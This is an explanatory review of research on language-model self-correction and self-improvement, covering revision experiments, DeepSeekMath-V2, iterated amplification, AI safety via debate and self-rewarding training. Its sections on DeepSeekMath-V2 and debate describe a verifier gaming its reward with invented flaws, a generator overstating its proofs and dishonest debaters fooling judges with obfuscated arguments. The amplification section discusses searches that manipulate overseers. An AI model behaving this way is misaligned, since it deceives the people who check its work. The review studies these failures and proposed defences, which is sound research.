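CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options per question, so random guessing can show how much the answer key contributes. Suppose a program replaced each wrong answer from GPT-3.5 with a random guess among the remaining options, and guessed once more if that was wrong too. It would reach 87.9 percent without any critique, compared with 89.7 percent when the model critiques and revises its own answers.

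Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 changed many correct answers to wrong ones on this test. Huang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, and that asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards another option. The request isn't neutral, because it implies that the answer has problems.

Huang, Chen and colleagues found a different flaw in one of the Self-Refine tasks, where the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words. The requirement to use every word was unclear in the first instruction, but the critique step involved checking for missing words. Revision raised the share of words included from 44 to 67 percent, largely because the critique step made the requirement clear. When Huang, Chen and colleagues put the requirement in the first instruction, a single draft included 81.8 percent of the words, and revising it lowered the share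 to 75.1 percent.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also compared revision with majority voting, using nine answers per question for each. In the revision method, called "debate", three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticised each other's solutions over two rounds. Debate got 83.0 percent of the GSM8K problems right, compared with 76.7 percent for a single answer and 88.2 percent for a majority vote over nine independent answers.

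### Unused knowledge and shared blind spots

A model may miss its own mistake because it lacks the knowledge to see it, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't apply it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. If a model corrects "1 + 1 is 3" in the user's message but not when it is inserted into the model's own answer, the failure can't be due to a lack of arithmetic knowledge.

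Tsui tested 14 open models that had no special training in reasoning. On average, their accuracy was 64.5 percent lower when a mistake appeared to be their own than when it appeared to come from elsewhere. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of this difference. This supports the defenders' premise B1, that a single pass does not use everything the model contains.

But Tsui had planted those mistakes, and many were ones the models would rarely make. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made themselves and attributed them to a user, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. Changing the apparent author therefore leaves most of a model's natural errors in place. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the errors they missed, or they may have failed to use it for some other reason, and the experiment doesn't show which.

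*Verification Mirage* (2026) gives more direct evidence for the shared-error objection. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model wrote each one. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of the other models, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how hard each mistake was to spot. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of another model's mistakes would accept roughly 70 to 90 percent of comparable mistakes of its own.

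Using a different model as the critic is of limited help because models often make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard in that analysis, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

### Measurements from 2026

Newer measurements are more mixed than the negative result of 2023, but papers still cite that result as a general finding about language models. For example, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) relies on it to argue that self-improvement stalls without outside feedback.

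*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that revised their answers without tools or answer keys. The gains were largest on 3-SAT logic puzzles, where a model can check its answer clause by clause. Mistral Large's score rose from 34.6 to 65.0 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6 to 93.6 percent. The models replaced a right answer with a wrong one on at most 2.1 percent of these puzzles, but on as many as 13 percent of the questions in the other reasoning and knowledge tests. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, gains were about 1 to 7 percentage points. Within a varied set of reasoning tasks, revision helped more on those that two other language models had rated as easier to verify.

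Revision can also do harm when a task has no definite mistakes to fix. In Codenames, a game of one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns and scored worse. Stav and colleagues found that revision can improve on a first answer, but they did not compare it with voting, so their results don't show that it is the best use of the extra computation.

In Zhang's survey of 29 open models, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of 28 on yes-or-no questions about a passage. In a further experiment on those questions, the average accuracy of 11 models fell with each of five instructions, and pressing the models harder to change their answers lowered it further. The largest gain on arithmetic was Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17 to 43 percent, but 17 percent is an oddly low score for school problems. Test procedures differed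 between models, and in the Phi test about half of the first attempts hit a length limit. Some of the apparent corrections elsewhere may therefore be second chances to finish or format an answer.

### Models that check their work without being asked

In all these experiments, someone told the model to re-examine its answer. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and often stop partway to check a step or try another approach. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a well-known example, R1-Zero. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, its rewards came from fixed rules that checked, for example, whether the final answer matched the correct one or a program ran properly. R1-Zero began to pause and reconsider during training, although no one had given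 it worked examples of reflection.

The pretrained model that R1-Zero started from already showed this behaviour before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that it wrote phrases like "wait" and "verify the problem" when tested on 500 mathematics problems. R1-Zero did so more often, but answers with more reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much the checking helps. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point where a model reached a possible answer. More than 90 percent of the later reflections confirmed the answer already reached. The text after the first answer made up between 17 and 48 percent of the total and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. These figures exclude any backtracking before the first answer,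 where checking may be most useful.

Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models on solutions containing between one and six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text constant. The models trained on the most reflection were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the least. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. This is a form of distillation, as B3 requires, but other models wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers.

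A model can also be trained to revise its answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewarded a model for reaching correct answers on its second attempt. On competition mathematics, the share of wrong answers it fixed rose from 9.5 to 14.5 percent, while the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones fell from 15.8 to 1.4 percent. Revision improved mostly because the model learned when to leave an answer alone, and a second attempt now raised accuracy by 4.4 points.

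### DeepSeekMath-V2

Rewarding correct final answers doesn't work for proofs, which may have no numerical answer to check and can reach a true conclusion through bad reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) therefore trained a language model to judge proofs.

The researchers began with 17,503 competition problems and had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to those that were complete and rigorous, 0.5 to those with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to those that were fatally flawed. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and give it a score. The verifier's reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s*′ is the verifier's score and *s* is the expert's, provided it kept to the required format.

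This left a loophole, because the verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score but listing flaws that did not exist. So the experts also rated the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used those ratings to train a "meta-verifier", which checks whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. Its rating became a further factor in the verifier's reward. The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

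The proof generator learned from the verifier's scores. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. A lack of knowledge can hardly be the whole explanation, because in each round the generator started from the verifier's weights. To correct this, they rewarded honest assessment as well:

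reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high only if the generator's mark for its proof agrees with the verifier's and the meta-verifier finds the analysis sound. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a generator that claims full marks earns nothing, while one that correctly explains why the proof fails earns 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

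As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new training data. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and used repeated meta-verification to confirm the flaws it reported. A proof got a low label if enough analyses gave it that score and were confirmed, and a label of 1 if no reported flaw was confirmed. In unclear cases, they discarded the proof or sent it to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. They say the labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no figure.

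For the hardest problems, the final model kept a pool of proofs, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best ones, for up to 16 rounds. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The experts' grades are strong outside evidence for the system as a whole. The evidence that repeated revision improved the proofs is weaker, because the verifier scored the proofs in the experiment that tested this.

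### Whether skills learned from outside rewards count

R1-Zero learned from answer checks, and DeepSeekMath-V2 learned from expert scores. When such a model later corrects an answer without an answer key or expert, a critic can object that the correction still depends on the earlier outside information.

In one sense that is true of every language model, because pretraining also supplies information from outside. If earlier rewards disqualified a loop, pretraining would too, and the information objection would amount only to the claim that a model cannot learn from nothing. The definition of a closed loop concerns what enters while the loop runs. The earlier rewards also did not contain the answers to the new questions. A pupil who has been taught to check a subtraction by adding can find mistakes in sums her teacher never saw. If a model does the same, that is evidence against I3, because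 the model improves without new information about the right answers.

The 2023 models often made their answers worse when asked to revise them, and the clearest improvement came from training with correct answers. That improvement doesn't show that a model could have learned to judge its answers reliably on its own, and critics of the bootstrapping argument can fairly say that it depended on outside information. Defenders can still claim that feedback on some questions can make a model better at others where it receives none. This transfer has limits, since answer keys in mathematics don't teach a model how to verify a date of birth.

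Transfer may also stop helping after a few rounds. Song and colleagues found that a fixed judge becomes less useful as the generator gets stronger, and the same could happen to a skill learned once from outside rewards. To test this directly, researchers could stop all outside rewards, train the model on its own revisions of answers to new problems, and use an answer key only to measure the result. The last two rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2 came close to this, but Shao and colleagues' results do not separate what those rounds added from what the expert labels had already achieved.

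## Splitting a question into parts: the amplification proposal

Voting and revision both give the model the whole question on every call. A program can instead split a hard question into easier ones, have the model answer each separately, and combine the answers. This idea is the basis of Paul Christiano's plan for training AI systems to do work that people can't evaluate without help.

### From approval to amplification

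In Christiano's first version, from 2014, a person named Hugh oversees an AI agent named Arthur. Arthur takes whichever action it predicts Hugh would rate most highly. This approach is only as good as Hugh's ratings, and Hugh may be a poor judge of an agent smarter than he is. Christiano therefore lets Hugh consult Arthur when deciding on a rating. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then help to oversee one that is slightly smarter still.

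Arthur, the program, needs only examples to train on, so it asks Hugh, the overseer, for a real rating in some fraction of cases and learns to predict the rest. At first Arthur gives Hugh little help with rating, but as it learns, the two judge better together and the later ratings improve. Christiano called this bootstrapping and thought it could continue until the limit was the technology rather than the overseer.

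In 2016 he extended the idea from ratings to behaviour in general. *Capability amplification* means using a system A to build a better system, A⁺, however inefficiently. The procedure can call A many times, and the people running it can add their own thinking. Suppose someone asks A whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and A doesn't know. The person running the procedure asks A three other questions:

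- How do you quantify solubility? By measuring how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water.
- How much table salt dissolves in a litre of water? 360 grams.
- How much sugar does? 2 kilograms.

The person compares the two amounts and replies that sugar is about six times as soluble. A already had both numbers, so the procedure brought out knowledge that was hard to extract. However, the person chose the questions and made the comparison, and in a closed loop the model would have to do both. An error in one part can also make the combined answer wrong. If A had recalled 3.6 kilograms for salt, A⁺ would have named the wrong substance.

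Distillation then trains a new system to give A⁺'s answers immediately, and the new system replaces A in the next round. People call this alternation iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification. It has the same outline as AlphaGo Zero's training, but it delegates to copies instead of searching through moves.

To describe how far the process can go, Christiano writes A ⪰ B if we would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation likely to arise. A system C is *reachable* from A if either

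- A⁺ ⪰ C, or
- some system B is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

Each system in the sequence may be worse than the amplified version of the one before it, since distillation may lose something. Ideally, every system could be reached from a trivial one that never outputs anything. An *obstruction* divides all systems into a lower and an upper group, where amplifying a system in the lower group never produces one as good as any in the upper group. In premise B4, the defenders claim that a model can complete at least two rounds before it meets an obstruction.

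Christiano also offered a more worrying candidate than the random function. Suppose the task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity, and each person in the process works for only one day and has never encountered calculus. Nobody can learn the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who must somehow still write correct sentences about it. Christiano admitted that this sounded like a hard problem.

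### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the same weakness. His *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) includes Christiano's replies.

One objection concerns the comparison with Go programs. A Go-playing network could run repeatedly on its own internal state, with its moves getting somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone could then train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, run that for another 200 steps, and so on. But the original network's moves may stop improving at some point, however long it runs. Nothing in this set-up records who won, so the network can judge its play only by its own evaluation. Training a second network to reach that evaluation sooner doesn't correct it. AlphaGo avoids this problem, Yudkowsky says,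 because its search ends with a precise outside measure of winning.

Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each person has little time.

This concession matters more for a closed loop than for Christiano's plan. In a closed loop the model takes the human's place, so the limit is whatever the model would conclude after unlimited reflection. Those conclusions could be far better than the answers it gives in a single pass, in which case distillation could improve the model a lot. But they could also be worse, as GPT-3.5's answers to common-sense questions were when it reconsidered them without an answer key.

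Yudkowsky's second objection is about ideas that are too big for any one worker. Each worker starts with concrete arithmetic, can get as far as algebra by evening, and then stops for good. Yudkowsky asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that conveys it well enough for an engineer to use. The workers could jointly run a program that makes the invention by following rules for passing symbols around, but then the program would be doing the thinking, and each worker might as well be an "immortal dog" trained to operate a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time).

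Christiano replied that the way to settle this was to run the experiment with a different task, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He expected amplification to manage tasks that looked harder to him, but this prediction does not explain how the workers would do them.

The third objection is that sound parts don't guarantee a sound whole. In John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese. Searle used the example to argue that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese either. Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion, that a system can have a property its parts lack. If the system understands something that no worker does, their good intentions don't constrain it, because none of them can tell whether the result is being used for good or ill.

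Christiano accepted that well-meaning workers can carry out a calculation that has bad aims, but he argued that bad aims result from particular optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding the pressures, and repeat. Yudkowsky doubted that agents could be combined this way. One obvious way to get better results from weak agents is to generate huge numbers of outputs and keep those the agents approve of most, and he expected such a search to find outputs that manipulate them. Christiano agreed about the danger and said the dispute was over "the decomposability of cognitive work".

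### Whether hard thinking comes apart

If a hard problem splits into parts that a worker can understand, nobody has to run an opaque program or search for whatever wins approval. Otherwise, the system has to use one of those methods or go without the answer. Both the ability of the amplified system and its good behaviour therefore depend on whether hard problems can be split this way.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post tried to find where the splitting would fail. A defender of the proposal asked whether 100,000 scientists who each think for a week, one after another, really couldn't match one scientist who thinks for a year. The sceptic granted that they probably could, but didn't believe that ten million scientists with ten minutes each, about 190 years of thinking in total, could match one scientist with a week. The sceptic argued that a scientist with a week can spend a day or two absorbing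 what the others have found and then build on it, but one with ten minutes doesn't have time to do this and becomes a "human transistor".

The defender replied that knowledge can be split as well as work. Each person might represent one constraint on a theory, without anyone holding the whole theory in mind. But the sceptic's doubt was whether people could reason well with knowledge split this way.

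Sudden insight is another difficult case. In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. In the announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, he wrote that the approach could be fatally flawed if some important parts of thinking are too big to learn safely from a person and can't be safely split into smaller ones. A reader gave the example of working on a problem for months until a solution suddenly comes to mind. We can't observe how our minds do this, so we don't know what the parts would be.

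The defender's answer to such cases was to generate many candidate ideas by brute force and split up only the evaluation. That brings back the search Yudkowsky warned about, so the proposal depends on the evaluation being good enough to withstand it. It also turns amplification back into generating and judging, so everything that makes a model a poor judge of its own answers applies here too.

Whether the amplified system is more able is a separate question from whether it still has good aims. A group of decent one-day workers might never invent the wheel, while a group that ran a powerful search could become very capable and start deceiving its own members. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* adds that whether a system behaves well depends on its task. A spam filter, for example, is harmless as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Each round of amplification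 gives the system new tasks and more options, so showing that the new system behaves well on the old tasks isn't enough.

Only the first claim directly concerns whether a model can improve, but the two are hard to separate completely when there is no independent measure of success. If a system compares two public transport designs by asking about cost, usefulness and risk, whoever chooses those questions and weighs the answers also decides what counts as a better design.

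### Five algorithmic tasks

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the alternation of amplification and distillation on five small problems. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the question is where an item ends up after the rule is applied *k* times, with *k* up to 63. The other four were evaluating variables defined in terms of one another, summing a function over a pattern of inputs, finding the root of a tree, and finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points.

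A neural network learned to answer the questions without ever seeing correct answers to the hard ones. A hand-written program split the questions into parts. To apply the rule ten times, for example, it first found the result of five applications, then applied the rule five more times to that result. The program could look up only the result of a single application. At first the network's answers were random, but the program could work out two or three applications from lookups alone, and the network learned to copy those answers. The program could then use the network to work out four to seven applications, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63.

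The networks learned almost as quickly as ones trained directly on true answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training required tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification required only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the task. It required so few because a second network learned to imitate the splitting program.

Errors pass upwards in this scheme. If the network answers questions about five applications correctly 98 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets two such answers in a row right about 96 percent of the time. Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy was slightly lower at each level, but this drop didn't stop the network from learning these tasks.

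The shortest-path task contains something closer to self-judgment. The program queries the network for the first step on the path from one point to another. It then gets a second candidate, either by querying again or by picking a random neighbour, and checks that each is a real neighbour. If both are, the network estimates how far each one is from the goal, and the program keeps the one with the lower estimate. The network's distance estimates improve its choice of steps, and better steps improve the estimates.

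So a system can learn to solve problems that nobody has solved for it, as long as someone supplies the basic facts and a method for splitting the problems. This is evidence for B3 and B4. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, because the researchers already knew algorithms for all five tasks and wrote the splitting rules themselves. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

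### People who see only one step

Ought, a research organisation, set out to test that with people. It calls the idea *factored cognition*, meaning that a group completes a complex piece of thinking even though each member sees very little of it. Its experiment was about evaluating arguments rather than producing them. Christiano had argued that this distinction matters less than it seems to, since a group that can reliably evaluate arguments will find it much easier to construct them.

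Ought (2020) reported an experiment in which researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. When participants judged the main claim with no argument beneath it, their judgments were no better than chance. With one or two levels of argument, the combined verdicts were better than chance over a range of settings, because participants could spot implausible steps in some of the arguments for false claims.

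Ought described the analysis as exploratory and acknowledged limitations in its method. Beating chance is also a low bar, since one person could have read the review. And a film review doesn't require any idea that takes longer than a day to learn, so the experiment couldn't have detected the failure that Yudkowsky predicted.

### Language models that call themselves

Much stronger systems now do this kind of splitting, mainly to cope with very long inputs. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) presents a method that stores the input outside the model. The model writes code to inspect the text, cuts it into pieces, calls itself on the pieces and uses the results to decide what to do next. Earlier methods also delegated parts of a task to further calls, but couldn't handle an input longer than the model could read at once.

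Two later works summarise the method's results. According to *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026), it maintained strong performance at one million tokens on OOLONG, a test of reasoning over long texts, while models that read everything in a single pass got substantially worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, used recursively, outperformed the larger GPT-5, used normally, on difficult long-context tests and cost less per query.

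That is good support for B2, since the same weights give better answers when a program divides the work. It is weaker support for amplification as Christiano conceived it, because the divided work is mostly reading, and a text is far easier to split than an idea. The code also supplies error-free steps, which a closed loop lacks. These comparisons also involve no distillation, so they don't test whether a second round would help.

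A theorem might seem to settle the matter in Christiano's favour. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that any computable problem has a recursive decomposition. In this scheme, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also describes it, the model opens a separate context for each subproblem, solves it there and returns only the answer. If each context has room for S(n) symbols on a problem of size n, such a model can solve any problem that takes up to

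exp(O(S(n)))

steps of computation. A model with a single context would need one of that length. Leaving constants aside, a recursive model whose contexts hold 20 symbols could do what would otherwise need a context of hundreds of millions.

But the theorem is about working memory. It shows that a decomposition exists whenever some program solves the problem, not that a model could find it. The pieces also don't have to make sense to whoever handles them. The theorem therefore allows what Yudkowsky considered the wrong kind of decomposition, in which one-day workers run a Turing machine. He never denied that they could do this.

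### Debate

Even when a decomposition exists, it can be far too large to write out. An argument in which every claim rests on two others, down through 20 levels, has over a million claims at the bottom. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two copies of a system to argue against each other in short statements, after which a human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. In the recursive form of debate, one side challenges a claim, the other defends it with smaller claims, and they then dispute one of those. The judge follows only one path through the argument, so in this example the debate passes through 20 levels and ends at one of the million claims.

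Suppose one copy has written a large software change and the other reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value. The author traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes one call to a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the installed version differs from the documented one. The judge then only has to check which version is installed.

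In amplification, a separate copy of the model answers each subquestion and, unlike a debater, has not been trained to defend a particular final answer. Proponents of debate hope that a lie in the main answer has to rest on a lie in a supporting claim, so that an honest opponent can trace it down to one the judge can recognize.

Early theory made debate look very powerful. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Real debaters have limited computing power, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported how much that matters.

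### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano ran debates with human debaters and judges, many of them on physics problems. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers found a remedy for most. To stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous wording, for instance, they let an opponent cross-examine a copy of the debater saved when the debater made the statement. But a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither knew where, and the researchers found no remedy for this.

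Suppose two debaters are arguing about a number several hundred digits long that is the product of two secret primes. Fast tests can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some value X and none above X apart from itself. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which, because if she could always tell, she could factor the number. Whichever range she disputes, her opponent splits it again, and the debate almost certainly ends at a tiny range that contains no factor. The judge then sees a true claim and rules for the dishonest debater.

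They doubted that this example would fool anyone for long, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments were harder to recognise, and there is a general recipe for making them. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right, and about 50 percent likely to be true if her answer is wrong. She assumes that claim, then picks another in the same way. If her answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand, so she almost certainly has a false assumption to build on, but neither she nor her opponent knows which one it is.

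Honest arguments can look much the same. Those that Barnes and Christiano wrote out for comparison were also long, and one side's case often depended on the judge being at least 99 percent confident about a small claim. Few judges can reliably tell 99 percent confidence from 96 percent, yet in an argument with 30 independent steps that all have to hold, 99 percent confidence in each step gives 74 percent confidence in the conclusion, and 96 percent gives only 29 percent.

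Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if random checking would find its flaws. The argument must be either small enough to search or robust enough that it fails only if it contains many flaws. They think this may be an important limit on amplification as well as debate. An amplified answer also rests on many smaller ones, and if one of them is wrong and nobody can tell which, distillation trains the error into the next model.

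A related difficulty is that not all knowledge can be laid out as an argument. An expert may be justifiably 90 percent sure of something because of long experience, yet be unable to write out steps that a layperson could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that even when an AI's computation is short, a version that a human can judge may be far too long to produce. A model that learned from vast amounts of text probably has a lot of this kind of knowledge, and splitting a question into steps won't necessarily bring it out.

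### The prover-estimator reply

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then chooses which subclaim to pursue and must say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she gets the direction right, and loses if she gets it wrong. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities as the standard.

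Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice has to pick one, and it is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he is off by about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can locate, though such an argument won her the debate under the old rules.

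The price is that Bob can also undermine a good argument by spreading small doubts over many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most

ρ × ε

Their example is a claim that most studies support a drug. Suppose 400 of 600 studies do. Overturning 100 of the 400 removes the majority, and if those 100 are chosen at random, each supporting study has a ¼ chance of being overturned. That is enough to change the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is 4, and it stays 4 for any number of studies if the same share support the drug. For a proof that fails if any of its *q* steps fails, ρ is *q*, so long chains of reasoning are unstable.

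The main theorem shows that an honest prover with a stable argument, who can answer all its subclaims, has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with *d* levels, whatever the estimator does. It also shows that for any prover who is right on a fraction *c* of questions, some estimator limits the average payoff to about *c*/ρ^(d+1), plus an error term that more computation can make small. Honesty therefore earns a higher payoff, and stability determines how soon training can detect the difference. With ten subclaims at each of five levels, a debate that checks at random would need on the order of 100,000 runs to catch a single flaw. If ρ is 4, the figure is closer to 1,000.

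The second half doesn't depend on stability, so an honest estimator can still resist a dishonest prover when an argument is fragile. But the protocol is less useful in such cases because it also rejects true claims for which the prover has only fragile arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical subclaims to a program that checks formal proofs and keeping debate for questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. An early version of the theorem relied on a faulty definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

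The theorem does not provide a working method. The proof constructs the honest estimator with a procedure that nobody could run, since every step requires the true answers. It shows that a fairly small estimator exists, but training would still have to find it. "Fairly small" is relative, because the bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3*q*), which is over a billion for ten subclaims. The paper reports no experiments with language models.

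The human judgment in the last round is also information from outside the model. The mathematics would still hold if a frozen copy of the model, or any other fixed source of verdicts, replaced the human. With a frozen copy, the procedure would reward answers that follow from the copy's verdicts on the smallest claims, whether or not those verdicts are correct.

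## What happens when the loop is repeated

Christiano's plan needs many rounds of amplification and distillation, and a model would likewise need many rounds to keep improving by training on its own verdicts. A gain in one round does not imply a gain in the next, because training changes both the answers and the judge, which shares weights with the model that writes them.

The earlier judge accepts 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, which raises the share of right answers from 40 to 64 percent. If those rates never changed, two more rounds would raise the share to 83 and then 93 percent. But filtering removes the mistakes the judge can detect and leaves the others. For example, 100 answers to a question might include 40 that are right, 40 with an obvious mistake and 20 with a convincing one. A judge that accepts 80 percent of the right answers, 5 percent of the obvious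 mistakes and 80 percent of the convincing ones still accepts 18 of the 60 wrong answers, so the first round again reaches 64 percent. The second round reaches only 66.5 percent, because few obvious mistakes remain, and no later round gets past two thirds. The generation-verification gap (the gain from filtering) falls from 24 percentage points in the first round to 2.5 in the second and 0.2 in the third.

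Meanwhile, the convincing mistake grows from 20 to 33 percent of all answers. The loop has entrenched a shared error, as E5 predicts, even though accuracy rose. The loop can also reduce the variety of answers. If the right answer to some other question turns up once in a thousand tries, a sample of 100 will usually miss it, and training then makes the accepted wrong answers even more likely. Accuracy would start rising again if training also taught the judge to reject the convincing mistake, so further gains depend largely on whether the judge improves along with the generator.

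### Two or three rounds

Song and colleagues repeated their filtering experiment on school arithmetic with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models reasoned in writing before judging each answer right or wrong, then trained on the answers they accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed in small and large models. When answers were judged only by the probability the model gave to "Correct", the 7-billion-parameter model had almost no gap left after one round. This method immediately pushed accuracy on individual questions to extremes, while written reasoning improved most questions a little.

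For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k (success in at least one of *k* tries) rose from round to round for small *k* and fell for large *k*. Song and colleagues suggest that the model fails to verify rare but correct answers, so it settles on wrong answers to some questions. They saw the same saturation and loss of variety on the harder MATH problems.

This satisfies the literal wording of the defenders' conclusion, B5, which says only that a closed loop can improve a model more than once. It counts against B4 if B4 is taken to mean that the loop can keep improving the model indefinitely. Song and colleagues had expected a limit because no new information enters the loop, but that isn't needed to explain the arithmetic above. There, improvement stalls at two thirds because the judge can't tell a convincing mistake from a right answer, whatever else the weights contain.

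### Training the judge too

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to let the judge improve with the generator. They started by training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 model-written judgments that agreed with human rankings.

The model then trained on its own scores. For each new prompt, it wrote four answers and scored each one three times, on a scale up to 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair. *Direct preference optimisation*, which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model, then made the higher-scoring answers more probable. Only two of the paper's three iterations used the model's own scores, because the first was the training on human data.

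GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The model won 9.9 percent of the comparisons after the first iteration, 15.4 percent after the second and 20.4 percent after the third. Its agreement with human rankings of answers also rose, from 78.7 to 80.4 to 81.7 percent, although the self-judged training rounds included no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging improves along with instruction following because it is itself a task given by instructions.

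This is direct evidence for B4, but the judge's agreement with people rose by only 3 points over the two rounds. Training on examples of judging had earlier raised it from 65.1 to 78.7 percent. The answers also more than doubled in length, and evaluators tend to favour longer answers. Over the same two rounds, accuracy fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent on school arithmetic and from 35.5 to 31.9 percent on factual questions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model use what it already knows, and they expect the effect to level off.

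Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that saturation comes from neglecting the model's ability to judge. They gave the model a third role, the *meta-judge*, which compares two of the model's own judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. They chose the answers on which the judge's 11 scores varied most, and trained the model to prefer the winning judgments. To stop answers from growing longer, they also favoured the shortest of the highly rated ones.

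They ran four rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after some initial training on human-ranked examples of judging. For comparison, they ran the self-rewarding method with the same control on length. These are the length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, in percent:

| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
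| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

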